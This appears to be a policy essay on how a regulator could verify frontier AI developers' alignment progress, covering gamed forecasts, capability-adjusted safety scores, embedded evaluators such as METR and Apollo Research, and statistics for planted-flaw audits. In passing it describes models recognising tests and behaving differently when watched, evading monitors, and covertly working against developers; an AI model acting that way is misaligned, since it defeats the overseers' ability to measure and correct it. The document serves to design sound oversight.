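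The easiest way to game predictions is to make them vague. A forecast that a model will cheat on between 1% and 60% of tasks is almost bound to come true. A company can also file many forecasts and rely on luck. If it files 20, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming true by luck, two will come true on average even if the company understands nothing. The regulator should therefore count every forecast the company files and compare each with a simple alternative, such as assuming that the new model will behave like the last one.

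A company also controls the model it makes forecasts about, so it can train the model to fit them. For example, if it forecasts that a certain internal signal will be weak, it can train the model until the signal is weak, whether or not the model's behaviour has changed. Forecasts of how the model will behave on tasks that outsiders choose later are harder to game.

Even if a developer doesn't game the milestone, a theory that correctly predicts the next model may fail on a much more capable one, for example because that model has information about the prediction. Still, correct predictions for several generations in a row would be some of the best evidence available that the developer's understanding was keeping up with its models.

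### When safety scores rise with capability

A company can do better on many safety tests just by building a more capable model. A model that knows more makes fewer factual mistakes, and one that follows instructions better may also follow safety instructions better. Richard Ren and colleagues found in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability.

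Models' growing ability to recognise tests makes this worse. When Ren and colleagues wrote, the main worry was that tests labelled as safety tests measured knowledge or skill. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may also score better because it can more easily tell what the test is for.

A regulator could adjust alignment scores for capability. Suppose that among past models, each extra point on a general capability test went with two extra points on an honesty test. A new model gains 5 points on capability and 11 on honesty. The capability gain predicts 10 of those 11 points, so the company's alignment work would get credit for one.

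Adjusting for capability fits the purpose of a progress obligation, which is to make companies do alignment research they would otherwise neglect. They already have strong reasons to make their models more capable. Some people will still find the adjustment unfair, since users benefit from a more honest model whatever the reason, provided the test measures honesty properly. For behaviour that gets worse with capability, such as evading monitors, the adjustment would help companies, because keeping the rate steady while models become more capable could count as progress.

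The adjustment is fairly crude because it assumes the old relationship between capability and honesty still holds, and because the result depends on which capability test the regulator uses. The regulator should not let companies choose that test after seeing their scores.

### Fewer failures per task but more failures in total

A company can also meet a milestone for reducing failures per task while its total failures rise, if use grows faster than the failure rate falls. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and do something seriously wrong in one of every 1,000, or 1,000 times a day. A year later, the company has met a milestone that required it to halve that rate to one in 2,000, but its agents now carry out four million tasks a day and fail 2,000 times.

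The company would have to cut failures per task by 75% to keep total failures steady while use quadruples. California's smog rules dealt with the same problem by requiring regions to offset growth.

A limit on the failure rate per task is fair for minor faults. If a model gives slightly wrong cooking advice once in every 10,000 conversations, a limit on total failures would penalize the company for gaining users. The total matters more for failures that could harm many people, such as an agent breaking into a computer system, because one extra failure is equally bad however many other tasks went well.

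Tasks also differ in size. An agent that works unsupervised for a day can do more damage in one task than a chatbot can in one answer, so failures per task could fall while the harm from each failure grew. A company could also lower its failure rate by splitting each long task into ten short ones and counting them separately. The regulator would need to define a task in advance and record how serious each failure was.

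### Fixed milestones or a menu

Milestones could also lock the field into one research agenda. Companies will fund whatever research counts toward a milestone, and legislators will probably choose the methods that look most promising when they write the law. If those methods stop working, developers may have to keep using them while better ideas lack staff and computing power.

Sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, show how quickly this could happen. Auditors used them to find the hidden objective in the 2025 game, so a law written that year might well have required them. In 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tools gave their AI investigator little benefit overall, although they helped it find one behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because the tools provided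 so little useful signal. Sparse autoencoders may yet improve, but it would have been a mistake to make every developer depend on them.

Specifying what a company must achieve while leaving the method open would help. A planted-flaw test, for example, doesn't require auditors to use any particular tool. This approach helps less with a readable-reasoning milestone, which assumes that models will keep reasoning in writing. If developers moved to models that didn't, the milestone would either become meaningless or prevent the change. Preventing it might be good for safety, but legislators should make that choice deliberately.

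The other part is to let companies choose from a list of milestones and to revise the list regularly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends something similar for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. Each research agenda would have its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed, and teams could merge if one direction looked especially promising. The project would also keep reassessing whether it was on course to solve alignment. A regulator could similarly let companies choose, say, two milestones from a list of four each year.

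Every company might choose the two easiest milestones, much as carmakers used partial credits to meet California's zero-emission quota with cars that still produced exhaust. Making one milestone compulsory would limit this. A planted-flaw test is probably the best choice, because it is the only one of the four in which the examiners know the right answers beforehand.

Companies would lobby for easier tests each time the list of milestones came up for review. Before removing a milestone, the regulator could require published evidence that it no longer measures anything useful. A company's failure to meet the milestone would not count as such evidence. Replacing a test would also make it harder to compare results from one year to the next, though the regulator could reduce this problem by running the old and new tests together for a year before dropping the old one.

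## How a supervisor could verify alignment progress

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, staff from the evaluator METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The exercise is a good guide to what outside examiners can and can't establish inside a frontier developer, although it wasn't directly about alignment.

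### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

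METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's combined measure of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

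METR also checked what Anthropic had written about the subject in its August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but judged that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

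Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier report, published by Anthropic in February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

The public cannot check METR's own work nearly as well. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot redo the analysis. A second opinion would be especially useful here because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

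Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. The November subject was unusually sensitive because it concerned how to build AI faster. Evidence about alignment should often be easier to publish, since a rival would learn very little about how to train a better model from the number of planted flaws that auditors found.

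METR's figure of two measures the speed of research, not whether Anthropic's models have become easier to align. The method would not transfer directly to alignment, because there is no combined index of alignment to track over time. But if the estimate is right, alignment researchers have about half as long as before to prepare for each advance in capability.

### Evaluators inside the companies

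Dario Amodei's September plan, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), would embed independent evaluators in every frontier developer, with access like an employee's. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the step on its own, and the access is meant to be permanent, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI.

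Evaluators can learn more if they have access to a model during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hacking incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the final model also cannot tell whether the developer removed a bad tendency or trained the model to stop showing it.

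Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had employee-like access and that Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the six METR staff can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

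OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside organisations. The known terms vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can redact certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
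| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

METR will also work at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plan, under which METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run. This is much closer to checking alignment than the work at Anthropic was.

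Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Its staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve each person Transluce sends. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

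Two of the restrictions would be a serious problem for a supervisor. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents mistakes, but an employee may be the only source for a failure that nobody wrote down. The ban on publishing results about internal models could also hide results about the most capable ones. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is useful, but the committee is not a public authority.

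METR took no fee for its assessment at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though OpenAI is covering the computing costs. Working without a fee removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it also means the checks depend on what donors will fund and whom the companies invite, which would be a weak basis for a legal duty.

### When auditors stop depending on their clients

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to commission environmental audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants with the state's pollution regulator.

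The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit.

For about half of the plants, the researchers made three main changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
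3. They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a practice known as back-checking.

In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal variation between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

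The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how well any one of them would work alone. A law that paid AI auditors from a central fund but let developers choose them might achieve much less. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose and hire their verifiers, much as Gujarat's plants did, although the verifiers would need a licence.

Back-checks worked because a second team could measure the gases from the same chimney. Nobody can measure a hidden objective that arose by accident in the same way, but a planted flaw has a known right answer, so a supervisor can catch an auditor who reports it wrongly. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors, because only a few organisations can examine a frontier model. A supervisor might have to rotate three or four teams among the developers, and each team would soon know who was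 likely to check its work.

### How many tests are enough

Even an honest auditor can mistake luck for progress. If a developer's auditors find 14 of 20 planted flaws one year and 18 of 20 the next, the rise from 70% to 90% looks like a big improvement, but it could be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a result. The auditors missed eight of the 40 flaws, six in the first year and two in the second. If their ability had not changed, those eight misses would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40. Six or more would fall in the first year about 12% of the time, and a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 24% of the time. This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.24, far above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. The auditors may well have improved, but 40 flaws are too few to show it.

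With 40 flaws a year and the same percentages, the p-value would be about 0.048, which barely passes. Results also vary from year to year, so a supervisor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 70% to 90% would need roughly 70 flaws each year, which would mean training a lot of models. The flaws should also differ, unlike those in Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models, because five models with the same flaw provide less information than five with different flaws.

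Running the old and new auditing methods on the same models would help, because then neither method could benefit from an easier set. But 20 flaws could still be too few to show an improvement. If the new method found the original 14 and four more, the usual test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.125.

A supervisor needs more trials to verify a lower failure rate. If a model fails on average once in every 1,000 tasks, the chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without failing is 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at 2,995 tasks. The supervisor therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the supervisor needs about 4,700 in total.

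The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand versions of 300 basic tasks might provide little more evidence than 300 trials, which could only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. If the model recognises the tests, adding more of them will only measure more precisely how it behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves in real use.

### A procedure for checking claims

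A supervisor could combine the Gujarat safeguards with tests large enough to detect real changes. For a planted-flaw milestone, it might work like this:

1. Before the research starts, the developer and the supervisor record the exact claim, the test, the pass mark and the number of trials.
2. The supervisor's staff secretly plant flaws in copies of the developer's newest model, using several methods, and mix them with clean copies. They keep the list of flaws away from the developer.
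3. The developer's auditors examine all the copies and hand in their answers and complete working records by a deadline.
4. A second team, which the supervisor picks at random and pays, repeats a random sample of the examinations without seeing the first results.
5. The supervisor publishes a graded finding.

The first step is necessary because companies' own promises are often too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the paper found that loose wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment.

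The recorded terms should also cover uncertainty. Suppose a rule applied once research had become twice as fast, and the evidence was METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A developer would argue that 1.9 is less than two, and a critic would point out that the interval extends well above two. The law could require the developer to show that it had probably not crossed a danger threshold, and should require it to show that it had reached an alignment milestone. The developer would bear the burden of proof in both cases, which is reasonable because it holds most of the evidence.

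Secrecy in the second step prevents the developer from training its auditors on the answers. The supervisor could publish a cryptographic hash of the list of flaws beforehand to prove that nobody changed it afterwards. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. The supervisor should retire the test models after each round and could then release some to researchers. Planting flaws in a frontier model requires access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the work would have to happen on the company's premises, on machines that its staff could not inspect.

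The developer should get a limited number of attempts. If a developer that has made no progress has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, five separate attempts give it a 23% chance of passing at least once.

The supervisor could use four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Effect on a capability limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The result met the pass mark and the second team confirmed it | The developer may go further |
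| Promising | The result points the right way, but chance could explain it | The limit stays and the developer may take a larger test |
| Not demonstrated | The evidence is missing or too weak | The limit stays |
| Contradicted | The second team found the claim to be wrong | The limit stays and the supervisor investigates |

If the milestone was an improvement on the previous year, the rise from 14 to 18 would be "promising". These grades, like bank supervisors' grades, leave room for judgement, but when the two teams disagree, the stricter grade should apply until someone explains the difference. The supervisor could also grade the evidence separately from the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does something similar, judging a report's main claims on three dimensions, including whether the report provides adequate information. A single pass or fail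 would have obscured METR's view of the August report, that Anthropic was right about the risk but too confident about the threshold.

Every published finding should state that the procedure tests for planted flaws, not natural ones.

### Staffing, capture and trade secrets

METR's assessment of one question at one company took two and a half people 11 weeks, about 27 person-weeks of work. If a supervisor checked four milestones at five developers twice a year, and each check took as much work, it would need about 24 full-time examiners. Repeating a quarter of the checks would take another six, bringing the total to about 30. That is a small staff for a regulator, although the European team enforcing the whole AI Act has only 36 people.

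Qualified people will be harder to find than money, since AI companies want to hire the same ones. Short assessments also limit how much evaluators can test themselves. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. A levy on frontier developers could pay for competitive salaries and for permanent teams at each company. AI agents could do much of the routine auditing, provided the supervisor first measured how many planted flaws they caught. The supervisor could also hire existing evaluators such as METR, which already gives technical help to the European AI Office.

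Capture, in which examiners come to favour the company they examine, is a greater worry because the field is so small. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic was also able to edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, although METR approved the final text.

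METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would not have written that Anthropic's February report failed to support its conclusion. But Gyges is right about authority, because an evaluator that needs an invitation to get access does not fully meet Anthropic's own criteria for independence. Those criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

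A law could give the supervisor a right of entry that the company cannot withdraw. It could also ban examiners from holding shares in developers and make them wait, for example, two years before joining a company they had examined. OpenAI's programme already includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotating examiners and rechecking their work would help limit the effect of friendships with company staff, which no rule can prevent. The supervisor should choose the examiners, and a company should be able to object only on specific grounds such as security.

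An examiner who sees everything could leak a company's trade secrets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key giving access to public models in March of that year, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Examiners should therefore study the most sensitive material on the company's own machines and take away only what their findings require.

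Companies could propose redactions, but the supervisor should make the final decision and keep a complete copy for itself and any second team. The public version would include the test, the scores, the grade and a description of everything removed. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should see METR's full November report, by subpoena if necessary. It would be simpler to give legislators a routine right to read such reports in private. Secrets about AI training go out of date quickly, so the supervisor could publish much of the withheld evidence after a year or two.

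Some delay before publication is also reasonable for findings such as a security hole that criminals could exploit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before they are published. The law should set a maximum delay, such as 90 days, and the supervisor should receive the finding immediately.
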